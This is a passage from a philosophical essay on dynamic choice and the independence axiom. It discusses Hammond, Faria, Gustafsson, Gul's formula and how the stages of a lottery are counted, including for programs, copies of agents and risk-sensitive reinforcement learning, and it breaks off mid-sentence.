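Hammond applies this multiplication rule from the ends of the tree back to its start. He therefore treats a 20% chance of 4,000 in two draws and a 20% chance in one as the same object before considering the agent's preferences. He relies on multiplication just as much in his paper on non-Archimedean probabilities, which extends the theory to infinitely small chances. There he rejects several ways of describing such chances because, under them, the probabilities at separate draws don't determine a unique probability for the whole path.

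Hammond's 1988 paper opens by calling it an "almost unquestioned" hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences. One can accept this hypothesis and still deny that the *extensive form* of a problem, which is the tree, is the same problem as its *normal form*, a table of complete strategies with their results. McClennen concluded in 1990 that Hammond's principle, applied at the first choice in a tree, requires the tree and the table to lead to the same choice. Many people have questioned this requirement, which is much stronger than the hypothesis Hammond started from.

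### Giving up plan reduction

One can reject the third premise by leaving the outcomes as they are and denying that only final probabilities matter. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, defends this response for Kreps and Porteus's agent. She uses three conditions from McClennen that together imply independence: dynamic consistency, separability and *plan reduction*. Under plan reduction, a plan is acceptable exactly when the single lottery with the same final probabilities is. Kreps and Porteus's agent works backwards from its last choice, so it keeps the first two conditions and gives up only plan reduction.

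In Faria's example, Anna is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. She can go and look now or find out later. The price won't change, and knowing it wouldn't affect anything else she does. In the standard model she must be indifferent, because both options give the same chances of the same bills. In Kreps and Porteus's model, a concave h lets her strictly prefer to find out later, and Faria regards this kind of preference as a way to represent hope.

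Faria argues that decision theory usually leaves people's desires alone, so it would be strange if it prohibited a taste for more or less gambling. She thinks plan reduction is attractive mainly because it makes the theory simple and tractable. She would keep it for simple decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella. She would also keep it for a planner who decides on behalf of others, because a taste for one form of gamble over another is personal. This restriction fits Bradley and Stefánsson's treatment of fair coin tosses, where they gave up separability but kept reduction.

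McClennen divides plan reduction into two parts. *Simple reduction* covers trees in which the agent makes one choice at the start and then watches the draws. The other part requires the tree and the table to lead to the same choice. Faria thinks that Kreps and Porteus's agent breaks only the second part, because their extra function applies just before a decision. But someone who decides today whether to toss a coin now or next week makes only one choice, at the start, and the final probabilities are the same either way. If they care when the coin is tossed, they seem to break simple reduction too, unless a date with nothing to decide counts as a decision. Segal's agent certainly breaks simple reduction, because it still cares about the number of draws after committing to the gamble.

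Hope is also the wrong defence for Segal's agent, because hope takes time and time neutrality makes that agent indifferent to waiting. The defence has to rely instead on Faria's more general point that people may like or dislike taking part in several lotteries.

It isn't clear that Kreps and Porteus's formula captures hope either. The economist Robin Pope has argued since the 1980s that standard theories leave out what people go through before they know an outcome, and she has criticised Kreps and Porteus's model as well. The formula gives her complaint some support. Take the agent that values an expected later utility of v at 10√v today. If a fair coin tomorrow will decide between 0 and 100, the agent values its position at 70.7. It also values a guaranteed 50 tomorrow at 70.7, although someone with a guaranteed 50 has nothing to hope for, so the formula adds nothing for the pleasure of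 waiting. Faria can still say that the model describes the choices a hopeful person makes, but it doesn't describe hope as something the person enjoys in the meantime.

### Writing the path into the outcome

Hammond could reply that if the number of draws matters to the agent, it should be part of the outcome. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a 2026 forum post with the same title as his 1988 paper, summarises his theorem. According to the summary, anything that ought to affect the decision has to go into the outcomes, including regret, sunk costs and even the decision process. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, but the person who posted it reports that Hammond called it very good. Hammond's 2022 paper also treats psychological regret as part of the outcome.

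An agent can use this reply to escape the theorem while accepting its premises. Suppose 3,000 received for sure has a utility of 3,300, while 3,000 or 4,000 won in a draw has a utility equal to its amount, and getting nothing has a utility of zero. The agent takes the sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, because 3,300 is more than 3,200. It also takes a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, because 800 is more than 750. It has made both of Allais's choices while maximising expected utility over its richer outcomes.

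That distinction isn't enough for Gul's agent with b = 1, which makes a similar switch when nothing is certain.

| Single draw | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 2,454.5 |
| 75% chance of 4,000 | 2,400.0 |
| 30% chance of 3,000 | 529.4 |
| 25% chance of 4,000 | 571.4 |

The agent prefers the smaller prize in the first pair and the larger prize in the second, although the only difference is that the chances in the second pair are a third of those in the first. All four options are risky single draws, so the number of draws can't explain the switch. The outcomes would have to include the odds as well, as in "3,000 won at 90%".

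The first premise then requires impossible trees, because it covers every tree that one could build from the outcomes. One tree must lead through two draws to "4,000 won in a single draw", and another must give "3,000 won at 90%" for certain. If we keep these trees, the agent has to choose between things that can't happen. If we leave them out, the proof of independence fails, because putting an option behind a draw changes its outcomes. The sure 3,000 becomes "3,000 after one draw", so what the agent does in the outright choice no longer determines what it must do in the tree.

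Hammond's 2022 version lets the available outcomes depend on the state of the world. For example, some outcomes may be possible only if the agent survives an accident. This change doesn't solve the problem, because any lottery over the outcomes available in a state can still appear at the end of any path consistent with that state.

If we leave out the impossible trees and put no limit on redescription, the premises exclude nothing, because we could label every outcome with the complete tree that led to it. No two separate problems would then make the same lotteries available, so the third premise would never apply. Even the agent that paid 348 to exchange its ticket and change back would satisfy the premises if we described its result as "3,000 after two exchanges" and said that it valued exchanges. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes a similar move in game theory. If consequences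 include only what people actually do, someone whose preferences depend on how another person would have reacted in a situation that never arose doesn't count as a consequentialist, but they do if the consequences also include those unrealised reactions.

### When may an agent call two outcomes different?

Faria lists several proposed limits on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. Allais would distinguish outcomes only if they differ in money, which rules out labels for the number of draws. Machina would allow any physical difference, which permits those labels because two draws are physically different from one. So whether the recursive agent can satisfy Hammond's premises depends on which limit we adopt.

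Faria thinks the best version is the one the philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991. Broome distinguishes two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million may feel disappointment that they wouldn't feel after losing an ordinary gamble, so Broome can treat the two losses as different outcomes. A liking for pointless exchanges of tickets probably wouldn't justify such a distinction.

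Broome's principle does not independently settle whether the number of draws makes outcomes different. It lets us distinguish winning 4,000 in one draw from winning 4,000 in two if it is rational to prefer one to the other, but the two sides disagree about whether that is rational. The principle does clarify what the agent has to do, which is to point to something about the second draw that could justify a preference, such as the strain of another wait.

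Faria objects that certainty isn't a feature of any single outcome, because a gamble is certain only if it pays the same in every state. Broome replies that what happens in other states can affect how a person feels in this one, and those feelings are part of this outcome. He acknowledges that fairness is harder to account for, since giving someone no chance is unfair whatever they feel. He answers that an outcome can include facts about what might have happened, just as a ship that rots under the sea without burning was still inflammable. Faria notes that by 2006 Broome no longer thought this kind of fairness belonged in the outcomes.

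She also raises the problem of impossible prospects. Savage's version of expected utility theory requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives "a million with the anxiety of a gamble" in every state. That prospect is impossible because an agent who is certain to get a million has no gamble to be anxious about. Broome agrees that people may have no preferences about such prospects. But he points out that an agent could still maximise expected utility without ranking them, and he suspects that one could prove the theorem without them. Faria replies that Broome offers no proof. In 2000, Pope similarly argued that elaborated outcomes leave too few conceivable lotteries for the usual axioms to apply.

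Faria adds that if we do keep all these prospects, the agent must also rank Allais's original gambles, without the added feelings, and the paradox returns. This is less convincing, because an agent could satisfy independence for those gambles and say that nobody ever faces them.

Her strongest objection here is about prediction. She cites Lara Buchak's complaint that redescribing outcomes breaks the link between an agent's choices in similar situations. Once we know how Segal's agent ranks single draws, we can calculate what it will do in any tree. If we instead write the path into each outcome, "4,000 after two draws" is a new prize whose utility we have to find out separately, and so is "4,000 after three". Giving up plan reduction is the better answer to Hammond because we say openly that the agent rejects one of his premises, and we can still make predictions that could turn out to be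 wrong.

### Regret

Hammond's 2022 paper bases the case for independence on avoiding regret. He takes the idea from Savage's story of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order it with a radio for a total of $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until the man reflects that, if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Hammond uses "regret" to mean regret over a foreseeable mistake like this, not disappointment at an unlucky draw.

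Hammond calls a set of preferences *prerational* if there is a way of behaving in every finite decision tree that never leads to results that are regrettable according to those preferences. The agent doesn't have to behave that way. For choices with known odds, he proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete, transitive and satisfy independence. When some odds are unknown, they must also satisfy a strict form of Savage's sure-thing principle.

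On Hammond's account, the recursive agent makes a predictable mistake in the running example. The agent settles for a 25% chance of 3,000, although the tree also offered a 20% chance of 4,000, which the agent would prefer in a direct choice. But the tree offered that 20% chance only in two draws, and the agent would also reject the two-draw version in a direct choice. Hammond finds a mistake because his definitions treat the one-draw and two-draw versions as the same.

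The regret argument therefore persuades only someone who already accepts reduction, or who comes to accept it on reflection. Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a test that allows for the second possibility, under which behaviour is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of their choices. Hammond prefers Savage's approach, because Gilboa's lets people regret following the axioms. By Gilboa's test, paying for fewer draws could be irrational for some people but not for others.

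### Dominance

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) doesn't use Hammond's third premise. One of its arguments needs only two principles. The first is that an agent shouldn't follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan it could follow. The second is that rational preferences should never force an agent to break a requirement of rationality.

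An agent might prefer 3,000 to the 80% gamble but, before the first draw, prefer a 25% chance of playing the gamble to a 25% chance of the 3,000. Whichever plan it follows, it acts against a preference at some point, so Gustafsson concludes that its preferences are irrational. But his prospects can have other lotteries as prizes, and the recursive agent prefers the 3,000 both before and after the draw. The argument therefore supports compound independence, which the recursive agent already satisfies.

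Gustafsson's argument against Allais's choices is more threatening. It adds two principles. A strict preference should survive a small enough fee, and an agent should prefer one prospect to another if the first gives a better final outcome at every matching probability. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two choices the agent faces. In each, the agent can take one option for free or pay 10 for another, and a single draw settles any remaining risk.

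| Coin | Option with a fee of 10 | Value | Free option | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 3,000 for sure | 2,990 | 20% chance of 4,000, 75% chance of 3,000, 5% chance of nothing | 2,904.8 |
| Tails | 20% chance of 4,000 | 434.4 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 428.6 |

Gul's agent with b = 1 pays the fee in both cases. Overall, this gives it a 10% chance of 3,990, a 50% chance of 2,990 and a 40% chance of losing 10. The free options would have given it 4,000, 3,000 or nothing with the same probabilities, so paying the fee leaves it 10 worse off in every outcome.

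Dynamic consistency doesn't stop the recursive agent from paying both fees. Folding back, it assigns a value of 1,286.3 to paying both fees and 1,254.0 to taking both free options, so it plans from the start to pay.

Gustafsson says that his dominance principle doesn't assume the point at issue, because none of Allais's choices violates it when taken alone. That is true for most defenders of those choices, and he notes that Buchak, for example, accepts an even stronger dominance principle. But the recursive agent violates Gustafsson's principle when it pays 60 to have its gamble settled in one draw, because the principle compares final outcomes and ignores stages. The dominance principle and the principle about small fees together come close to reduction itself. If an agent preferred one draw to two with the same final probabilities, it would still prefer the single draw after paying a small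 fee, which would violate dominance because the fee makes every final outcome worse.

So Gustafsson's argument also relies on reduction, and the recursive agent can reject the dominance principle for trees while accepting it for single draws. This is harder to defend than rejecting a rule about multiplying probabilities, because the agent would have more money without the fees whatever happened. Giving up reduction blocks Hammond's proof, but the agent still needs a reason to think the stages are worth the fees.

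### Stages or memory?

A resolute agent can make Allais's choices and avoid this loss. It accepts that only final probabilities matter but rejects Hammond's second premise. If it ranks whole plans by Gul's formula with b = 1, its best plan is to pay for the sure 3,000 on heads and take the free 25% chance of 3,000 on tails. It values this plan at 1,360.0, compared with 1,357.1 for taking both free options and 1,347.1 for paying both fees. Because the formula respects dominance for single lotteries, the agent never chooses a plan that leaves it worse off than another available plan at every matching probability.

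In return, it has to let the coin affect what it does after the coin has landed. On tails, it takes the free chance of 3,000, which is worth 428.6 on its own. If it had been offered the same two options without a coin toss, it would have paid the fee, because the other option is worth 434.4. It therefore has to remember that heads was possible and what it would have done on heads.

The recursive agent doesn't need this memory and never acts against its current preferences. But it has to accept that two prospects with the same chances of the same sums can differ in value, sometimes by a lot. It will pay for fewer draws, refuse some free information and pay both fees in the coin example. It also needs an account of what counts as a separate draw, which the resolute agent doesn't need.

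Resolute choice is the simpler way to keep Allais's choices for an agent that cares only about money and the odds of getting it. The agent only has to keep a record of past draws and follow its plan. Giving up reduction makes more sense for someone who minds the stages themselves, as Anna minds hearing the price of parking during her holiday.

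## What decides how many stages a lottery has?

An agent that rejects reduction needs a rule for counting stages, because the same gamble can have a different value under each count. Suppose the agent in the running example has already committed itself to the gamble, so it needs to get through a 25% draw and then an 80% draw to win 4,000. Under Gul's formula with b = 1, the gamble is worth 444.4 if the draws form one stage and 381.0 if they form two. Here are two ways to run it:

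- A machine makes both draws this afternoon, a second apart, while the agent watches.
- A clerk makes one draw on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and puts both results in an envelope. The agent opens it on Wednesday.

| What marks off a stage | Machine | Envelope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The day on which chance acts | One stage, 444.4 | Two stages, 381.0 |
| A moment at which the agent learns something | Two stages, 381.0 | One stage, 444.4 |
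| A point at which the agent has a choice | One stage, 444.4 | One stage, 444.4 |
| How the agent thinks about the gamble | Either | Either |

### Dates, news and choices

*Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) distinguishes lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. The modeller lists the dates in advance, which makes the stages easy to count, but the gamble itself doesn't determine whether the dates should be days or seconds apart.

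It also matters whether a stage is dated by when chance acts or by when the agent learns the result. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) describe the preference for early or late resolution in this model as purely psychic, and distinguish it from the value of early news about income for planning. A psychic preference presumably responds to what the agent knows, so a draw made on Monday and revealed on Wednesday shouldn't matter until Wednesday. But Nielsen's subjects treated outcomes differently depending on whether they had already been determined, so some people may also care about when chance acts.

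Most of the reasons people give for disliking stages, such as disappointment, concern learning the results. But a single moment of learning is hard to define. If the clerk writes the results on separate lines, the agent reads Monday's result a fraction of a second before Tuesday's. If that counts as two stages, the agent would pay up to 63.5 for a sheet that gives only the final result.

Dillenberger describes the relevant variable as how often the agent evaluates the outcomes of a random process. This suggests that each evaluation is a stage, and reading two lines of a letter might involve only one. But an agent that could choose when to evaluate would wait until both results were in. It would value the machine's draws at 444.4 and have no reason to pay for fewer of them. Paying makes sense only if the agent can't help evaluating when news arrives, much as people can't help feeling disappointed.

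There is also a good argument for counting choices. The agent gave up reduction to stick to its plans, and it can abandon a plan only where it has a choice, so it could multiply probabilities everywhere else. But suppose someone interrupts the machine after a successful first draw and offers the agent 1 for the gamble, which is worth 2,666.7 by then. The agent would never accept, yet expecting the offer lowers the value of its prospects from 444.4 to 381.0, because the offer creates a choice point.

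This rule also makes the agent willing to pay for commitment again. In the running example, the agent would pay up to 15.9 to choose before the first draw instead of after it, as the sophisticated agent would. The two agents would differ only in how they rank a plan that neither would carry out.

The rule also doesn't fit what people do. The investors in Bellemare and colleagues' experiment had no choices to make between draws, but they still invested less when they heard each result. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the 3,000 even when they had to commit before the first draw.

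### How much can the count change?

The stakes can be much higher than 63.5, as they were when the casino let a majority of fair coins decide an even chance and showed the agent every toss. With b = 1, the agent gives the better result of each toss one third of the weight, and heads is never worse than tails in this game. For a prize of 1 and an odd number n of coins, folding back therefore gives the average payout with coins that land heads only a third of the time:

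$$V_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\left(\tfrac13\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{n-k}.$$

This value falls from 0.333 with one toss to 0.259 with three and about 0.0003 with 101. It tends to zero because the share of heads among many such coins will almost certainly be close to one third, which makes a majority of heads extremely unlikely.

Dillenberger proves that, for certain agents, any lottery can be split into stages so that its value comes as close as one likes to that of its worst prize. The proof covers agents that value a two-prize lottery as a weighted average of the prizes' utilities, where the weight on the better prize depends only on its probability and is smaller than that probability unless the prize is certain or impossible. Gul's agent meets this condition whenever b is positive.

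Chances other than one half need a slightly longer construction. For a 75% chance of winning, the agent can play one majority game and, if it loses, play another. With 101 coins in each game, its prospects are worth less than 0.001, compared with 0.6 in a single draw. For a chance below one half, a preliminary draw decides whether the agent plays. If there are several prizes, the proof starts with the two largest and splits the uncertainty between them until the pair is worth hardly more than the smaller one. It then adds the next-largest prize and repeats the process.

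This can happen even if an agent doesn't dislike every extra stage. The rank-dependent agent that squares probabilities preferred two steps to one in an earlier example, but it gives the better result of a fair toss a weight of only one quarter. The value it assigns to the majority game therefore falls even faster, from 0.25 with one toss to 0.156 with three.

None of this needs much time, because a screen could show 101 tosses in a few seconds.

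### Can the agent ignore extra stages?

Time neutrality guarantees that adding or removing an empty stage, at which nothing is settled, never changes a lottery's value. If the same held for every stage, merging the two stages of a compound lottery without changing the final probabilities would never change its value either. Every compound lottery would then be exactly as good as the matching single-stage lottery, which is the reduction axiom. By Segal's theorem, an agent that satisfies this axiom, compound independence and continuity must maximise expected utility.

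A weaker rule that merged only draws less than, say, a second apart could still turn a whole day of draws into one stage. If coins landed every half second all day, each toss would merge with the next. Starting a new stage at each tick of a clock would prevent this, but the agent would then value two draws half a second apart at 381.0 if a tick fell between them and 444.4 if it didn't, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about the tick.

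### What happens as stages get shorter?

The exact division would matter less if shorter stages had smaller effects. Whether they do depends on how the agent treats small risks.

Suppose a sum of money starts at zero and moves up or down by 100/√n with equal probability at each of n steps. For every n, the final sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The table compares an expected-utility maximiser, whose utility for a sum x is −exp(−x/100), with Gul's agent (b = 1), who watches every step.

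| Steps | Expected utility | Gul's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −43.4 | −33.3 |
| 4 | −48.0 | −66.7 |
| 100 | −49.9 | −333.3 |
| 10,000 | −50.0 | −3,333.3 |

With four times as many steps, each step is half as large. The expected-utility maximiser's dislike of a small risk is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so each step reduces the value of the process by about a quarter as much, and the total reduction stays about the same. For Gul's agent, the reduction is proportional to the size of the step, so each step reduces the value by half as much and the total reduction doubles. If this agent heard only the final sum, it would value the whole process at about −28 for any large number of steps.

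The small changes in the expected-utility column come from the shape of the final distribution, not from watching. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) shows that, for a similar agent, folding back with an expected-utility certainty equivalent gives the same value no matter how finely one divides time.

Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, use this property of small risks to build a version of Kreps and Porteus's model in continuous time. News arrives as *Brownian motion*, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. The agent's utility V from present and future consumption then changes according to

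$$dV_t=-\Big[f(c_t,V_t)+\tfrac12 A(V_t)\,\sigma_t^2\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dB_t.$$

Here f combines current consumption c with V and reflects the agent's impatience, B is the Brownian motion, and σ measures how strongly news moves V. A represents the agent's attitude to risk and is negative if the agent dislikes risk. Because A multiplies the variance per unit of time, the effect of risk on V builds up steadily and stays bounded as the steps shrink. The function that combines the present with the future also has to change with the length of a period. Otherwise, dividing a year into more periods would change the agent's impatience over the year.

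Kreps and Porteus showed that their agent can find its best strategy by working backwards, and Duffie and Epstein derived the continuous-time version of this method. But one constant-elasticity form of the continuous-time model needed a separate proof that the utility exists, which Duffie and Lions (1992) gave in *PDE solutions of stochastic differential utility*.

The continuous version is less helpful to someone who wants to keep Allais's choices. Duffie and Epstein show that when news arrives continuously, nobody can tell from an agent's actions whether it values each moment's risk by expected utility or by one of several smooth non-expected-utility formulas. These include Machina's smooth preferences and smooth members of the betweenness family. Such formulas behave like expected utility when the risk is small enough, as it is at every moment here. The agent may still care about when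 it learns things, as Kreps and Porteus's agent does, but the feature that allowed Allais's choices no longer affects its actions.

This result does not apply to Gul's formula because the formula has a kink at the lottery's own value. The same kink makes the costs in the table keep growing, so an economist who uses the formula has to choose the length of a period. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki used months to calculate the timing premium. If Gul's agent watched a random walk like the one above every day instead of every month, with the same b, the cost would be about five and a half times as large.

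Hansen and Miao find the opposite problem in the smooth ambiguity model. Suppose a sum will either rise by 100 or fall by 100 over a year at a steady rate, and the agent thinks each equally likely. Assume that its utility equals money, its φ is −exp(−v/100), and it learns nothing about the trend during the year. It values the prospect at −43.4 if the year is one period, −12.4 if the year is divided into four, and −0.5 if it is divided into 100, so the effect of its ambiguity aversion shrinks towards zero. Hansen and Miao restore the effect by raising the agent's ambiguity aversion in proportion to the number of periods, which keeps the value at −43.4 in this example. They admit that the adjustment is ad hoc when they introduce it, then justify it by showing that it gives meaningful results in the limit.

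We could do the reverse with Gul's agent and keep the random walk at −33.3 by lowering b as the steps get shorter, but the agent would then no longer make Allais's choices when a quick draw settles the gamble. b would have to fall below one third with six steps and to about 0.07 with 100, and an agent with b below one third prefers the 80% chance of 4,000 to the sure 3,000.

### The tree the agent has in mind

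The remaining candidate answer is that the number of stages depends on how the agent conceives of the problem. Hill argues that dynamic consistency concerns plans, so we have to judge it by the possibilities the agent actually plans for. His argument is about agents with multiple priors, but the same point applies when the odds are known.

His investor knows only that the new drug has a one-third chance of performing regularly, so she faces the same problem as the agent with the 90-ball urn. She would rather bet on "regular" than on "good", but prefers "good" if both bets also pay when the performance is bad. If the company then reports that the performance isn't bad, separability requires her to rank the two bets the same way in both versions, so it seems she must reverse one of her earlier preferences.

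Hill replies that this assumes she expected only to hear whether the performance was bad. She might have thought the company would probably say nothing. On his definition, dynamic consistency requires her to prefer one bet to another now only when she expects to like it at least as much in every contingency she envisages, and more in at least one. In his example, she would prefer "regular" after hearing "not bad", but in the version with the extra payment she would prefer "good" if the company said nothing. Her preference in that version therefore depends on what happens, so she can consistently prefer either bet at the outset.

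Hill supplies beliefs under which the investor makes Ellsberg's choices, ignores the past and meets Hill's definition of dynamic consistency. She gives silence a probability of two thirds and a report of "bad" a probability between one twelfth and one sixth. Combined with what she would believe after each report, these probabilities give a worst-case chance of winning of 27.8% for "regular" and zero for "good". With the extra payment, the worst-case chance is 38.9% for "regular" and 52.8% for "good".

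If she did expect to hear only "bad" or "not bad", Hill's condition would require her set of priors to be rectangular, and she wouldn't have Ellsberg's preferences. He concludes that an analyst who finds a consistent agent with non-rectangular beliefs should recheck the tree, because the agent probably has a different tree in mind.

An obvious objection is that this lets the agent choose its stages to suit its choices. An analyst could never show that it was inconsistent, because any apparent lapse would count as evidence that it had a different tree in mind. Take the agent that paid 15 to exchange its ticket for the gamble and 333 to change back. It could say that it had pictured both draws as one event when it planned and noticed the extra stage only when it got there, but it would still have lost 348. Hill allows that people whose later preferences surprise them may escape the charge of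 irrationality, "though perhaps not of foolishness".

Hill looks for separate evidence of what the agent expects. Suppose the investor will choose a bet later but can rule some out now, as a committee does when it draws up a shortlist. If she keeps both bets, she presumably envisages contingencies in which each would be best. Hill gives axioms under which such shortlists can be represented by a set of possible future beliefs. The axioms don't require these beliefs to fit her current preferences, so she could still turn out to be inconsistent. He offers this as proof that envisaged contingencies have behavioural meaning, and leaves a practical way of measuring them to future research.

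Shortlists can show which news an agent expects before it chooses. In the running example, an agent that keeps only the gamble expects no report on the first draw, while one that keeps only the 3,000 expects to hear that it got through. But shortlists can't show how the agent divides up the draws that come after its last choice. For that we would have to look at what it would pay, and a price alone isn't enough. An agent that values a coin toss for a prize of 1 at 0.259 might have b = 1 and imagine three tosses decided by a majority, or it might have b = 1.86 and see one toss. To separate b from the number of stages, we need a draw we already know the agent treats as a single stage. Such a draw may be hard to find, since even a roulette ball slows down gradually, and a spectator's hopes can change several times before it stops.

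An agent's own count of stages can still explain its choices if the count is fixed beforehand and applies to every choice. An agent that pays 60 to avoid watching two draws must also treat those draws as two stages when it plans a bet on them. Otherwise it could have treated them as one stage and kept the 60.

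## Are the stages well defined for an artificial agent?

A program does several things between a random event and its next action, and more than one of them could count as the moment when the uncertainty ends. Its stages could therefore be counted in different ways, even though its designer can inspect every operation and fix the count before the program makes any choices.

### Two lines in a log

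Suppose the agent in the running example is a program that has already committed to the gamble. A server makes the 25% draw, then the 80% draw, and writes each result on its own line in a log. The program can fetch both lines in one call or in two separate calls. As before, the gamble is worth 444.4 when evaluated as one stage and 381.0 when evaluated as two.

| What ends the uncertainty | Both lines in one call | One call per line |
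| --- | --- | --- |
| The server makes a draw | 381.0 | 381.0 |
| Data reach the program | 444.4 | 381.0 |
| The program works out what the data mean | Either | Either |
| The program writes a result to memory | Either | Either |
| Training changes the program's parameters | 444.4 if both lines enter the same update | 444.4 if both lines enter the same update |

The third and fourth rows depend on details most programmers would consider trivial. A program that fetches both lines at once may still interpret them one at a time, and one that makes two calls may leave the first line unread until the second arrives. A language model given both lines in one prompt is even harder to classify, because it processes them in parallel but its internal state at the end of the first line can't depend on the second. The two results therefore have an order but not separate times.

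Many programs keep the same parameters after training. If only a parameter update counted, as in the last row, nothing would ever be settled for them while they were in use.

If the designer wrote the valuation formula into the code, each step at which the code applies the formula is a stage. A programmer who merges two functions to make the program faster may therefore change what it prefers. If the program learned its behaviour in training, there may be no such step, and we must again infer the stages from what it will pay for lotteries.

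I think the most defensible rule is that a result is settled when it can first affect what the program does. This rule ignores an unread line in a buffer, and it stops the program from acting on a result in temporary memory while treating it as unknown. But as with counting choices, giving the program something trivial to do between the two lines can lower the value of its gamble. No theorem favours this rule over the others in the table.

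### Uncertainty that ends by thinking

A program can also settle a question by calculation alone, with no random event and no new data to log. Suppose we replace the first draw with the question of whether two particular binary digits of π are both zero, and the second with whether a particular decimal digit of π is below 8. If all these digits are far beyond any the program has computed, it might reasonably give these chances of 25% and 80%. It seems to go through two stages if it calculates one answer and then the other, but only one if it runs a single routine that prints only "won" or "lost".

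A longer calculation has many more places to put a stage. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a conjecture survives a series of checks, and the program gives it a 50% chance of surviving them all. Under Gul's formula with b = 1, the ticket is worth 33.3 if only the final verdict counts as a stage. If there are ten equally hard checks and each is a stage, it is worth 26.1, and with more checks its value falls towards 25. The value drops much further when the reasoning swings back and forth. If the answer depends on which way most of 101 equally weighty considerations point, and each is a stage, the ticket is worth almost nothing, as with the 101 coins.

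The best-known formal treatment of this kind of uncertainty is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors. Their algorithm gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them in steps while a separate process proves more theorems. They proved that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits by betting against these probabilities.

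The theorem doesn't determine how many stages a calculation has, even if we treat each day as a stage. Its criterion concerns only the long run, so the algorithm would still satisfy it if we changed the probabilities on any finite number of days, and any calculation that finishes does so within a finite number of days. The designer also chooses how much the theorem-proving process does each day.

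Counting every step of reasoning as a stage is unworkable for another reason. To fold back, the agent has to forecast how each step might change its estimate, and that forecast takes more reasoning, with more steps. Counting only final answers avoids this, but the designer then has to define a final answer. A proof might establish two lemmas in turn, the first of which the agent gives a 25% chance and the second an 80% chance. It is hard to believe that the bet should lose 63.5 of its value because someone stated the lemmas separately.

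### Copies that learn at different times

One program may run as several copies. Suppose one copy reads the first line of the log, another reads the second, and a coordinator is told only whether the gamble won, so the coordinator goes through one stage. For the system as a whole, the gamble has two stages if the system counts as learning whatever any copy learns, but only one if it counts as learning only what every part knows.

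This affects behaviour if the choice between the 3,000 and the gamble is still open. A copy that reads the first line and sees that the draw succeeded would take the 3,000. The coordinator, which chooses without reading either line, would gamble. Each is dynamically consistent given its own stages, but the system's choice depends on which of them makes it. Copies of an expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice in both positions.

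One could settle this by naming a single component as the agent and counting only the information that reaches it. An engineer could use this rule, but it makes the system's preferences depend on how its components are connected. It also gives the named component a reason to leave information with the others.

### Risk measures in reinforcement learning

Programmers already build valuations of this kind in *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the *return*. Most aim for the highest average return, but those worried about rare disasters may instead use a *risk measure*, a formula that turns a distribution of returns into one number. A common choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst returns, such as the worst 10%.

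A *static* risk measure applies the formula once, to the whole return. A *nested* risk measure applies it at every step, starting with the last:

$$R_t(X)=\sigma\big(R_{t+1}(X)\mid \mathcal F_t\big).$$

Here X is the return, σ is the one-step formula, and 𝓕ₜ is what the agent knows at step t. This is the same procedure as folding back. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which describes both kinds for reinforcement learning, lists ease of interpretation as one of the main advantages of static measures.

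*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which a program with nested CVaR at the 10% level accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. To see how, suppose the program loses 5 only if two events occur in turn, each with a 10% chance. After the first event, the worst 10% of outcomes all lose 5, so the program values its position at −5. Before the first event, the worst 10% of outcomes all lead to that position, so the value is again −5, even though the overall chance of the loss is only 1%. The value would still be −5 if the loss required six such events, which would make its overall chance one in a million.

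Static CVaR gives −0.5 for the two-event risk, because the worst 10% of outcomes are mostly zeros. The program therefore plans to accept the risk, even if it could escape after the first event for a loss of 4. But if that event occurs and the program applies the same formula to what is left, it gets −5 and accepts the loss of 4 instead. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* calls this reapplied version "fixed" and contrasts it with a "precommitted" version, which sticks to its original plan. The fixed version is the agent that changes its mind, and the precommitted version is the resolute agent.

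Nested measures keep plans consistent over time, but they depend on how finely the problem is divided into steps. *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance* (2020), for example, defines a nested measure only relative to a chosen division of time. Static measures avoid this dependence but generally don't keep plans consistent.

### Which valuations are both?

In *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) show that, under some conditions, the certainty equivalents of expected utility are the only time-consistent valuations that depend only on final probabilities. The conditions include that more is better and that values respond continuously to changes in the payoffs. The agent may use any formula at later dates, as long as it ignores branches that can no longer happen and agrees with the initial valuation.

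Their proof shows why so few preferences are left. It starts with a small fair coin toss, plus whatever fixed sum makes the agent indifferent between accepting and declining it. By time consistency, the agent is also indifferent to a long series of these tosses, even one that stops as soon as the running total reaches some limit. With suitable limits, such a series can reproduce the final probabilities of any lottery almost exactly. If only those probabilities matter to the agent, the value it places on the small toss determines the value it places on every lottery.

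Gul's formula fails this test badly. With b = 1, it values a single fair toss for 100 or −100 at −33.3. A series of fair tosses for 1 or −1 that stops when the total reaches 100 or −100 gives the same even chance of each outcome, but an agent that folds back through every toss values the series at almost exactly −100.

If adding a fixed sum to every outcome must also raise the value by that sum, the only possible valuations are

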